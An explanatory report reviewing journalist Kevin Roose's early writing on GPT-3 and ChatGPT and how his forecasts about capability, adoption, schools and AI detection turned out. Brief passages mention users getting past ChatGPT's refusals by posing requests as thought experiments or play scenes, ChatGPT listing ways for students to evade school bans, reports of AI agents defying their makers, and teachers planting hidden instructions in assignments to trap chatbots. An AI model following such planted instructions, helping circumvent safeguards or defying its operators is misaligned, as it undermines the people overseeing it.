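# Kevin Roose's early writing on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and how his expectations turned out

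## What Roose wrote about GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and which statements were forecasts

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) and the technology industry. He was a technology columnist at The New York Times for about a decade. While there, he created and hosted the podcast Hard Fork with Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. Both have since left the show. Roose now writes for The Atlantic, and Flynn and Fischer (2026) reported in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* that the two were starting a new programme about AI with NPR. Roose wrote his early articles on language models at the Times for a general audience, most of whom had never used one.

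### Language models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of writing. At each step, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure compares that prediction with the actual token and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right prediction more likely next time. To write a passage, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It answers questions the same way, since an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Developers usually set the model to pick at random among the more likely tokens, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can produce a different passage each time.

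OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, put its size at 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, and its training text at 499 billion tokens. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and gave only approved users access, through a programming interface with a waiting list, so most of the public saw only samples that someone else had picked. Dale thought its worst weakness was that nothing in the method ties the output to the truth. It often answered questions correctly and often did not, and a user who did not already know the answer could not tell whether it was right.

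OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3, and anyone could use it free on a web page. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. On WNYC radio's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI* in January 2023, Roose contrasted ChatGPT, which would write a poem or finish computer code on request, with the customer-service chatbots that airlines use, which can handle only a few kinds of question.

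### Before the first article

Roose came to GPT-3 later than some of his colleagues. His paper, The New York Times, ran a news report on it in November 2020, *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020), but he seems to have written no column about it that year. Each December he gave "Good Tech Awards" to projects he admired. The winners in *The 2020 Good Tech Awards* (2020) included pandemic volunteers, makers of wildfire software and the vaccine scientists, but no language model. *The 2021 Good Tech Awards* (2021) included an AI system, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but not GPT-3. These omissions are weak evidence about his opinion of the technology, because he chose winners for their social value.

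Roose's book on automation, *Futureproof*, came out in March 2021, according to *The AI Guy* (Murphy, 2021). When he discussed it on Fresh Air's *The Age Of Automation Is Now*, his examples included a Chinese lender that approves loans by algorithm, factory-scheduling software and YouTube's recommendations. The publisher's description of a revised edition mentions ChatGPT, but it was written after ChatGPT came out, so it isn't evidence of what he expected in 2021. The usable record of his views on language models starts in November 2021.

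Other general-interest columnists had gone further by then. In July 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen (2020) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs* that GPT-3 could potentially beat Google on many searches, that it might someday serve as a therapist, that an ecosystem of companies could grow around it, and that it could improve rapidly. Cowen admitted he was not "a tech person", and he hedged nearly all of these claims with "potential", "perhaps" and "conceivably". He was evidently still content with the column years later, when he reprinted much of it without comment in Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now*.

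### The robot book review

Roose's first known article on GPT-3 was "A Robot Wrote This Book Review", which appeared on 21 November 2021. The Times had asked him to review *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, and he found the book forgettable. So he pasted the first several paragraphs of his review into Sudowrite, a writing app that runs on GPT-3, and had it finish the review. Tony (2021) reprinted the article in full in *New Book*.

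The first attempt got stuck in a loop about a book on a book on a subject on a subject. A few tries later, the program listed the names of technology companies instead of reviewing the book. Within minutes, though, Roose had five paragraphs he was willing to print. They recommended the book as the "go-to guide" to its subject, praised its scope, listed the fields it covered and noted its warnings about dictators who use AI for surveillance. Roose wrote that some of the output was better than what he could have produced. He then added what the program had missed, which was that the book's breadth made it shallow, that many of its recommendations were vague, and that it was not clear why the book existed. Near the end, he had GPT-3 complete a sentence he had started, and it produced a wish for a more technical survey of AI in a plain style. Roose ended by writing that he couldn't have said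 it better.

Roose's chosen output shows that GPT-3 could, at least once and with a person discarding the failures, produce several paragraphs that read like a newspaper review. A reader would need to see every attempt to judge how often it could do so. Dale had already complained about people running a prompt several times and showing off the best result. His main example was an essay that The Guardian credited to a robot in 2020, which its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight outputs. Roose was more candid, since he described two of his failures, but he gave the number of attempts only as "a few tries". That is at least consistent with an estimate Dale cites from the writer Gwern Branwen, who needed about five samples of GPT-3's fiction to find one worth showing, compared with 100 for GPT-2.

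GPT-3 wrote the review without the book's text, so its description of the book was a guess based on the prompt. It got the scope right, but it produced a rave even though the paragraphs Roose pasted in apparently included his own low opinion of the book.

His account of the experiment became more favorable over time, then less so. In an interview that TED (2022) published in July 2022, he called it "a little bit of a stunt", but also said that the result was as good as anything he would have written and that he had just added an introduction, though most of the criticism in the printed review is his. The following month, in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose (2022) wrote that he doubted his editors would have suspected anything if he had not told them beforehand. Because he had told them, nobody tested whether they could distinguish GPT-3's reviews from those written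 by people. Around the end of 2022, he said on Hard Fork that he had tried GPT-3 on passages of his own column. Scire (2023) quotes him as calling the result "passable, but it's not good."

### The two columns of 2022

In the August column, Roose mostly argued that AI was progressing so quickly that the public should take its potential and risks seriously now. His examples were OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, AlphaFold, people using GPT-3 to write screenplays and marketing emails, and Copilot, a coding assistant with more than a million sign-ups. He included the views of sceptics who regarded language models as glorified parrots and of optimists who wanted faster progress, and told readers they did not have to take a side.

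Roose asked politicians and regulators to learn how the systems work, or risk repeating what happened with social media after 2016, when ignorance in Washington led to gridlock and testy hearings. He asked companies to explain what they were building without playing down the risks, and said that if they refused, their engineers should talk to policymakers and journalists themselves. He also asked the press to explain AI better to non-experts. He admitted that journalists, himself included, had relied on outdated science-fiction shorthand and compared language models to Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of the *Terminator* films and *2001*. He promised to avoid hyperbole and Hollywood tropes.

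*The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT* (Roose, 2022) appeared on 5 December, five days after ChatGPT opened. It starts with a joke about robot overlords, but after that Roose keeps his August promise fairly well. He called ChatGPT "the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public" and reported that more than a million people had signed up in five days. He explained that the technology was not strictly new, but that giving the public something so powerful through a free and simple web page was. He described stunts that had spread on Twitter, such as a biblical verse about getting a peanut butter sandwich out of a VCR, and then more serious uses, such as finding errors in code and answering the kind of open-ended question that schools set.

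At least a third of the column is about ChatGPT's faults. It gave wrong answers even to simple sums, and Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, had temporarily barred answers written with it. It could not look up current events, and it seldom expressed a strong opinion on politics unless a user pushed it. OpenAI had set it to refuse improper requests, but users got around this by calling the request a thought experiment or asking for a scene from a play. Roose closed with the sentence "We are not ready" and the observation that GPT-4, reportedly due the next year, would be better still.

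Two of the ideas Roose relayed, that such a program might act as a therapist and that it might threaten Google, had already appeared in Cowen's 2020 column. At the end of December, in The New York Times' *The 2022 Good Tech Awards* (2022), he honoured OpenAI and two makers of image generators but called the ultimate effects of their work "still unknown".

### Sorting the statements

To judge how Roose's predictions turned out, one has to separate his own forecasts from the possibilities he raised and the views he reported. A forecast is a prediction he makes in his own voice. In December 2022, for example, he wrote that future releases of ChatGPT "will almost certainly close these loopholes", meaning the tricks for evading its refusals. A possibility is an outcome he says could happen. He wrote that ChatGPT's ability to use what a user told it earlier in a conversation "could make it possible"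 to build personalised therapy bots. A reported view is someone else's. He wrote that many educators had predicted the end of homework, but he did not say that he agreed.

| Source and date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| TED, July 2022 | AI will "very soon" write more of the internet's text than humans do | Own forecast |
| Roose, August 2022 | In a few years AI could generate the vast majority of photos, videos and text online | Possibility |
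| Roose, August 2022 | A 35 percent chance of economy-transforming AI by 2036 | Reported view (the analyst Ajeya Cotra) |
| Roose, December 2022 | Later releases will close the loopholes in ChatGPT's refusals | Own forecast |
| Roose, December 2022 | Personalised therapy bots | Possibility |
| Roose, December 2022 | The end of homework and take-home exams | Reported view (educators) |
| Roose, December 2022 | GPT-4 will come out in 2023 | Reported view (rumour) |

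The first two rows concern nearly the same development, but Roose worded it more firmly in conversation than he did in print a month later. Even the firmer version is qualified, because he added that the moment might already have come.

Two statements near the end of the December column are harder to classify. Roose wrote that maybe ChatGPT was the beginning of the end of white-collar work and a precursor to mass unemployment, an idea he credited to "some commenters". Or maybe it was "just a nifty tool", used mostly by students, jokers on Twitter and customer-service departments until something better replaced it. He attached no probability to either. A forecast has to rule something out, and together these statements rule out almost nothing. One of them would have looked right whether office work had collapsed by 2024 or everybody had lost interest in ChatGPT, so Roose earns neither credit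 nor blame for the pair. Readers could have judged it as a forecast if he had called one possibility twice as likely as the other.

Each claim gets one of four verdicts: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or too vague or too early to score. Roose gets some credit for noticing a possibility that came true, but less than he would for predicting it. When he reported other people's views, the credit goes mainly to them. "We are not ready" is too vague to score because he did not say who was unready, or for what.

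Roose could be much more definite when the format required it. Around the same time, he and Newton traded predictions for 2023 on Hard Fork, and Scire reported that Roose was "medium-confident" that the United States would ban TikTok before the year was out. The prediction was specific about the event, country and deadline, so anyone could check it. It was wrong, as BTW Media (2023) noted when the hosts looked back a year later. One miss at medium confidence is not very damaging, since a well-calibrated forecaster should miss fairly often at that level.

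The notes for that episode, Hard Fork's *SBF Arrested + 2023 Predictions + Your Questions Answered* (2022), also list "the end of homework as we know it" among the predictions, without attribution. It was probably Newton's, since his written list, Platformer's *13 predictions for platforms in 2023* (2022), includes an entry predicting controversies around the country over ChatGPT in education by spring break. So no forecast about language models from the episode can safely be attributed to Roose. A year later, he did make one that can be scored, predicting that an unrestricted chatbot would reach 10 million daily users in 2024.

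## How capable the models would become and how many people would use them

Roose made his most general argument about the future of AI on 16 December 2022, sixteen days after ChatGPT's release. In the Crooked Media podcast episode *Reading the GPT Leaves* (2022), the journalist Brian Beutler asked him whether the mistakes people had made with social media held lessons for AI. Roose replied that there had been at least a couple of mistakes, but he named only people's belief that social media wouldn't work. He said they saw Instagram and Twitter as places to post about breakfast and lunch, and assumed everyone would get sick of them.

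Roose heard people dismiss ChatGPT because its essay on John Locke would get only a B-minus in a college class. He found the B-minus impressive because the program "was invented like a week ago". He thought people should take seriously the possibility that the technology would work very well and that progress would continue at the same rate or accelerate, and should extrapolate from there.

Strictly speaking, this is advice about what to prepare for, and Roose did not say how likely continued progress was. But most of his early expectations rest on this reasoning, so it matters whether the reasoning was sound.

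### Judging a technology by its rate of improvement

The comparison with social media shows that people can be wrong to dismiss a new technology, but not that they usually are, because people tend to forget the dismissals that turned out to be right. Beutler also remembered the period differently. He recalled that people thought early social media was "pretty cool" and didn't worry about where it would lead. If he is right, few people doubted that the sites would catch on, and the mistake was failing to foresee harm.

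Some writers treated ChatGPT much as Roose feared. The New Republic called it a diverting way to spend a few minutes and enjoyed its Romantic odes to basketball players. *Collections* (2023), a blog post about ChatGPT in the classroom, was more careful. It assessed the program only "in its current form" and declined to discuss hypothetical later AI. That approach is sensible for planning the current term but poor for planning three years ahead.

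Roose knew that "invented like a week ago" was an exaggeration, because eleven days earlier he had told his readers that ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of a 2020 model. It is fairer to say that OpenAI took about two and a half years to get from GPT-3 to a B-minus, which is still fast but is a much slower rate of progress to extrapolate from.

Roose had a little evidence that progress would continue, though it didn't show for how long. He told Beutler that research had found that larger and more general language models handle queries better. In August, he had noted that DALL-E 2's pictures were four times as detailed as those of the version released a year before.

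It is also hard to say what "constant" progress would look like. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, writing about the state of AI in January 2026, observed that language models have improved gradually for years on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On tests of particular tasks, the same models seem to gain one skill after another suddenly. Someone could therefore correctly predict that the models would improve without knowing when they would learn a particular skill, such as algebra.

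### Two critics

Dave Karpf, who studies the history of the internet, replied to Roose's August 2022 column on the day it came out. He agreed with all three of Roose's recommendations but objected, mainly to the sense that a revolution was near. He chiefly criticized a 2021 essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years and, after the next decade, make scientific discoveries.

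Altman had illustrated the pace of change by comparing the present with 15 years earlier, before smartphones. Karpf thought a ten-year comparison would have shown slow change, because the internet of 2011 already had iPhones, Amazon, Facebook and YouTube. He also listed supposed revolutions that had fizzled, including Google Glass, 3D printing and free online university courses.

Karpf's better argument was about institutions. Even if GPT-3 could write average advertising copy at a fraction of the usual cost, a marketing executive would still have to tell the board that average copy was all the company needed, and Karpf doubted that many would volunteer. He also expected copyright law to constrain OpenAI, as it had constrained earlier internet companies whose admirers thought the law would collapse. He concluded, "We still have plenty of time," guessing that many industries would have absorbed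 narrow AI in 20 to 30 years.

Karpf was soon proved wrong about capability. He wrote that GPT-3's only use so far was as material for think-pieces about GPT-3, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 weeks later. By 2026, AI systems were making mathematical discoveries, well before even Altman had predicted.

The argument about institutions has held up better. In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, published in August 2025, Wallace-Wells still thought that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it. Roose himself had conceded part of the point in August 2022, when he wrote that improvements in AI often take a while to reach products that people use. Roose and Karpf disagreed less than the tone of Karpf's reply suggests.

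Bogost (2022), in *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think*, questioned what Roose's B-minus measured. The article came out in The Atlantic two days after Roose's December column and advised readers to treat ChatGPT as a toy, not a tool. ChatGPT wrote the article's first three paragraphs. In a passage that *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer's Impression of a Know-It-All* quotes at length, Bogost argued that whether prose is convincing depends on where people read it. Text that seems startling in a chat window looks terrible in a professional magazine. A teacher may accept an essay, or a manager a report, because it exists, is competent and arrived on time. On that view, a B-minus may reflect how teachers mark more than what the program knows.

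A year later, Willison (2023) picked out Bogost's line that language models are "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones", meaning they are good for playing with text and bad for finding things out. The advice to treat them as toys has aged badly, because a model's proof is correct if a computer has checked it, however it reads.

Models still produce the fluent nonsense that worried Bogost, but less often. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind's founder, described a shift since 2022 from a model that "hallucinated nonstop" (made things up) to one that mostly doesn't. When a model does make something up, the false answer still looks just like a true one.

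Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, had made the practical version of this objection eight days before ChatGPT was released. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* reproduces his list of reasons why voice assistants didn't yet use such models. He wrote that the models were unreliable, and that nobody knew how to dependably turn the words they produced into the actions an assistant has to perform.

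Companies have since built and now sell agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. But dependability is still a problem, and CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) refers to a "barrage of reports" about agents defying the people who made them.

### Mathematics, memory and refusals

Roose described ChatGPT's weakness at mathematics accurately and expected it to be temporary. In the January 2023 interview on WNYC, a teacher said he had always told students that only people could turn a word problem into equations, and asked whether he was now wrong. Roose explained that ChatGPT does not calculate but completes a sum the way it completes a sentence about *Huckleberry Finn*, so it sometimes gets simple sums wrong. He said the teacher could perhaps keep setting such problems for now, but that the next version might change this, and that he "wouldn't count on those word problems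 being ChatGPT proof forever."

The next version arrived about two months later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) lists scores of 92 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-3.5 on a standard set of grade-school word problems. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4's improvement, because OpenAI had included practice problems from the same collection in GPT-4's training text.

Later results bore out Roose's warning to the teacher. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

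The models improved unevenly, though. As late as 2024, chatbots that could solve hard algebra problems often counted only two r's in "strawberry", partly because models process text as tokens rather than single letters.

Roose was less accurate about ChatGPT's memory. In December he wrote that it could remember what a user had told it before, unlike "stateless" chatbots, which treat every request as a blank slate. On the radio, a caller who was writing a novel with ChatGPT said it remembered everything from seven days earlier. Roose agreed that it remembered everything a user had typed, and said he could come back a week later to a conversation about gardening.

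Roose described ChatGPT as able to remember past conversations, which was true only in a limited sense. Users could reopen a saved conversation and continue it, but the model could take account of only the last few thousand words, and each new conversation started blank. OpenAI began testing memory across conversations in February 2024, more than a year after Roose described it as an existing feature, and extended it to all of a user's past chats in April 2025.

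Roose predicted that later releases would "almost certainly" close the gaps in ChatGPT's refusals. He was partly right. OpenAI closed many of the early gaps, but people have kept finding new ones.

### Cotra's estimate

The most ambitious prediction in Roose's 2022 columns came from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020, she had estimated a 15 percent chance of "transformational" AI by 2036, meaning AI good enough to cause large economic and social changes, such as eliminating most white-collar knowledge jobs. Roose reported in August 2022 that she had raised the figure to 35 percent, citing the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3.

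It is too early to score this forecast, which has at least about nine years left to run. Even in 2036, a single outcome won't be enough to tell whether 35 percent was right, because an event with a 35 percent chance fails to happen about two times in three. Roose's readers could usefully learn from it that someone who estimated these things for a living had more than doubled her figure in two years, but still thought it more likely than not that the change would come after 2036 or never.

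### How many people took it up

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, provided the early count of a million ChatGPT sign-ups in five days. In mid-January, Roose told WNYC that he had never seen a consumer product take off like ChatGPT in almost 15 years as a technology columnist, and that the site was often too busy for him to get in.

He attributed this to the interface, because people no longer needed to know how to code or build their own program to use the model. He had made the same point a month earlier to his colleague German Lopez, saying that with ChatGPT a technology people had heard about "finally became real to them" (Lopez, 2022, *A Smarter Robot*).

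This explanation holds up fairly well. OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 a year before, and no comparable rush followed, so access alone wasn't enough. But OpenAI changed several things at once in November 2022, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The service was free, it had a chat window, and the company had trained the model to hold a conversation.

Wallace-Wells notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in 2023. In October 2025, Altman said it had 800 million weekly users. Roose deserves credit for recognising early that the launch was unusual, but he never predicted how many people would use ChatGPT.

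In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) give the best account of what all these people use it for. Several of them worked at OpenAI, so they had access to data that outsiders lack. They used software to sort about a million conversations from personal accounts, so no person had to read them. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Nearly four-fifths of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information, or help with writing.

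Roose suggested in December 2022 that ChatGPT might turn out to be a nifty tool for students, jokers and customer-service departments. People use it for much more than that, but in more mundane ways than most predictions of upheaval implied.

### Google, subscriptions and advertising

Roose reported in December 2022 that some people thought ChatGPT could make Google obsolete. That week, Language Log collected coverage of ChatGPT that included a New York Post headline that it could eliminate Google within two years. In January, Roose told WNYC that Google had declared an internal "Code Red" emergency because people might ask ChatGPT their questions instead, and that the company was scrambling to catch up.

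The strong version did not come true. Google's annual revenue from search advertising grew from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $198 billion in 2024, by which time the Post's two years had passed. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since it can rise while people search less if advertisers pay more for each click. Still, a business that was becoming obsolete would not usually grow by a fifth. The milder claim, that Google had reason to worry, looks right. Google has since put AI-written answers at the top of many of its results pages, which it might not have done so soon without a rival.

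Roose's remarks about money were among his most accurate. He told WNYC that each reply was thought to cost OpenAI between one and three cents and that chatbots "will be monetized". He imagined that some would carry advertising and others might charge a subscription. OpenAI started selling subscriptions about two weeks later and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026.

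Roose imagined a restaurant paying to be the answer when someone asks for the best place to eat. OpenAI instead said it would label advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. His forecast of advertising still came true, but it was a safe one, because few free internet services have found another way to fund themselves.

### AI-made content, propaganda and therapy

In July 2022 Roose said AI would "very soon" write more of the internet's text than people do. The next month he wrote that in a few years AI could generate the vast majority of the photos, videos and text "we encounter" online.

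The marketing firm Graphite (2025) tried to measure part of this in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. It took about 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran them through software that estimates whether a person or a program wrote a text. By late 2024, the software attributed about half of new articles to AI, and the share had stopped rising. Such software makes mistakes, especially with text that a person and a program wrote together. The sample leaves out social media posts, comments and messages, which make up much of what people write online.

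Given those limits, Roose's July forecast partly came true, at least for articles. His August possibility is harder to assess because it concerned what people encounter. Graphite found that AI-written articles seldom appeared in Google's search results, so AI probably wrote well under half of the articles people read. No measurement of photos and video seems good enough to settle the matter. The timeframe of "a few years" is also loose, so the possibility is still too vague or too early to judge.

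Roose also wrote in August 2022 that propagandists could use AI to spread targeted misinformation and distort politics "in ways we won't see coming." Propagandists did use the technology. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience. OpenAI could count only the campaigns it caught, so it is too early to judge whether AI has distorted politics as broadly as Roose warned it could.

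Roose thought ChatGPT's memory might make personalised therapy bots possible, and such bots now exist. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored those conversations, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of confiding in an ordinary chatbot, where there may be no such monitoring.

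### What Roose said later

By 2025 Roose was making firmer predictions. In his March column *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) wrote that AI systems had started to surpass humans in mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis. He expected one or more companies to claim, "probably in 2026 or 2027" but possibly in 2025, that they had created artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

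This forecast is much better than anything in the 2022 columns because it names an event and a period, which runs to the end of 2027. But it predicts what a company will announce, and a company eager for attention could fulfil it by defining AGI loosely. Roose expected arguments over whether the result was "real" AGI and thought they mostly wouldn't matter.

Roose's public statements in 2026 mix alarm with reassurance. He spent part of the year promoting his book *The AGI Chronicles*, which draws on more than 150 interviews with people inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to his website. In October, CBS News used his remark "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths" as the headline for an interview with him.

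In November, David Remnick of The New Yorker interviewed Roose about a year in which, according to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, data centres became an issue in the midterm elections and people constantly discussed job losses and even human extinction. The magazine titled its written interview "The Case for A.I. Optimism", and according to the summary in ponder's *The Case for A.I. Optimism*, Roose explains why not to "freak out, too much". He had said much the same in December 2022, when Beutler asked whether he worried about a robot apocalypse. Roose answered that you have to, but that it didn't keep him up at night.

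## What he expected in schools

Roose's December 2022 column barely discussed schools. He called ChatGPT "ominously good" at the open-ended analytical questions that teachers often set, and reported educators' prediction that homework and take-home exams were finished, but he didn't say what schools should do. Stratechery's *AI Homework*, an early response to ChatGPT, was bolder, naming homework as the one universal activity "under serious threat".

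Over the next few weeks Roose interviewed dozens of educators. He also gave a talk on AI to teachers and administrators in New York, who wanted to discuss only ChatGPT. By 12 January 2023 he was arguing in *Don't ban ChatGPT in schools. Teach with it* (Roose, 2023) that some publications had declared homework dead "perhaps a bit prematurely", and that schools should "thoughtfully embrace" ChatGPT as a teaching aid.

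### The argument of the January column

Roose's first reason for opposing school bans on ChatGPT was that a ban is "not going to work". A school can block a website on its own network and devices, but students have phones and home computers. He asked ChatGPT how a student might get around a ban, and it gave him five plausible methods.

He didn't think teachers could rely on catching students afterwards either. Programs meant to detect AI-written text, such as GPTZero, made mistakes, and a student could evade them by changing a few words or paraphrasing the text with another program. AI companies could add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a chatbot's writing, but students would soon be able to choose chatbots without one. Several teachers also told him that policing their students sounded worse than the cheating.

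His second reason was that ChatGPT could teach. Cherie Shields, who taught high school English in Oregon, had her students use it to outline an essay comparing two short stories, then put their laptops away and write the essay by hand. She said they understood the stories better as a result. Jon Gold, an eighth-grade history teacher in Rhode Island, had it write ten quiz questions about an article on Ukraine, and six were usable. Roose suggested ChatGPT could also be a debating opponent or an after-hours tutor.

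His main reason was that students would graduate into a world full of such programs and would need to know their strengths, biases and blind spots.

Roose advised teachers to treat ChatGPT like a calculator, allowing it for some assignments and not for others. Until the summer, he wrote, they should assume that students were probably using it unless someone was watching them with their devices put away. After that, teachers could replace take-home exams with in-class tests or discussions.

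The column mixes three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a ban stops students from using chatbots at all. The second is whether a ban protects classroom learning, which it might do even if every student used ChatGPT at home. The third is whether students learn more when they study with a chatbot. Roose's evidence on the third question was reports from teachers who liked the results, and Shields had no comparison class.

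### Whether bans stopped students from using chatbots

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City followed in January. Seattle had also blocked it, along with "five other cheating tools", as a district spokesman put it in *Don't Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It*. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* lists similar bans as far away as Queensland and New South Wales.

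Most of the well-known bans were short. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT by May 2023, and that the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules by August. Roose seemed to have won the argument, although the reversals show only that administrators changed their minds, not that the blocks had failed. There seems to be no good study comparing how much students used ChatGPT in districts with and without a block.

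National surveys show that use kept growing. The Pew Research Center found that 13 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2023. A year later, in a survey of 1,391 people aged 13 to 17, the figure was 26 percent. In autumn 2025, Pew asked 1,458 teenagers about chatbots in general. It found that 54 percent had used one for help with schoolwork, and one in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Some of the increase from 26 to 54 percent comes from the broader question.

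University students use chatbots more. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates in December 2024 and found that 88 percent had used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other content) for assessed work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Only 18 percent had put AI-written text directly into their work. Many of the others used it to explain ideas or summarise articles, which a teacher might not count as cheating.

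It is less clear whether students cheat more than they used to. For *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Lee, Pope and colleagues surveyed students at a few American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month stayed about the same, at roughly 60 to 70 percent. But the later survey was in 2023, when far fewer teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork.

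Roose correctly predicted that bans would not stop students from using ChatGPT. A ban may still reduce use, but he did not estimate by how much. His advice to assume that students were "probably" using it overstated teenagers' use in 2023, but it was a sensible rule for designing assignments and is closer to the truth now.

### Detectors and watermarks

Roose was right about the detectors of early 2023. In January, OpenAI released one that, by the company's own figures, caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul, Mao and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61 percent of them to AI, but they made few mistakes on essays by American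 eighth-graders. The difference probably arose because the detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI.

The best detectors have since improved a lot. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the strongest commercial program they tested almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium-length and long passages. It also held up fairly well against software designed to disguise AI text. Roose's prediction on WNYC that detection would be "very hard" in the future now looks too strong.

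However, even a good detector is a poor basis for punishing anyone. If 1,000 students each hand in 50 pieces of their own writing a year, a detector that is wrong about 1 percent of human writing will produce 500 false accusations. A detector also can't show whether a student who wrote every word got the argument from a chatbot.

Watermarks avoid some of these problems. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into favoured and unfavoured ones at each step, and the model picks the favoured ones more often than it otherwise would. If the rule favours half of the tokens, a person who writes 200 tokens will pick about 100 favoured ones, give or take 7 or so. A watermarked passage might contain 150, which would almost never happen by chance. Paraphrasing replaces many of the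 tokens and pulls the count back towards 100.

Roose's main objection to watermarking was that students could switch to other tools, and it has held up well. Google watermarks text from its Gemini models, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built an effective watermark and not released it. One reason was that many users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and its rivals didn't. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

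Some teachers have resorted to traps. The New York Times essay *I Teach Creative Writing. This Is What A.I. Is Doing to Students* (2025) describes hidden instructions that make a chatbot mention Finland or the singer Dua Lipa. Its writer doubts that such traps will work in the long term, much as the teachers Roose wrote about did. Overall, Roose was right that schools couldn't depend on detection, but he underestimated how accurate it would become.

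### Homework and exams

In December, Roose reported a prediction that homework would disappear. Teachers still set it, so he was right to call such claims premature. But a good essay written at home is now much weaker evidence that the student can write one.

Many universities have responded roughly as Roose advised. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students handwrite exams, had risen that school year by more than 30 percent at Texas A&M University and nearly 50 percent at the University of Florida. At the University of California, Berkeley, they had risen by 80 percent over two academic years. These figures come from campus shops at only three universities, so they show a trend but not its size.

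The University of Sydney has gone further, with a policy close to Roose's calculator rule. It sorts assessments into two lanes. Staff supervise the first in person and can forbid AI. Students may use AI in the second, because the university doesn't think it can enforce a ban on unsupervised work.

The advice has drawbacks that Roose didn't discuss. In-class tests use up teaching time, put slow writers at a disadvantage, and can't assess a month-long research project. The comparison with calculators also understates the problem. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can do the whole assignment. Helen Crompton, an education researcher quoted by MIT Technology Review, went further, concluding that teachers should throw out any assignment that ChatGPT makes easy to cheat on.

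### Whether students learn more with a chatbot

In a February 2023 survey commissioned by the Walton Family Foundation, 79 percent of the students who had used ChatGPT said its effect was positive, as did 88 percent of the teachers. But an experiment in Turkey suggests that students may not be good judges of its effect.

Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways:

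- with only their notes and textbook;
- with a plain chatbot running GPT-4, much like ChatGPT;
- with a guarded tutor, which ran the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. For each problem, teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

| | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook | Exam score without help, compared with notes and textbook |
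|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127 percent higher | No significant difference |

The students with the plain chatbot did better in practice because it was doing part of the work. Many just asked it for the answer, so by the time of the exam they had practised less than their classmates. They didn't think they had learned any less. Students with the guarded tutor avoided the harm, but their large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

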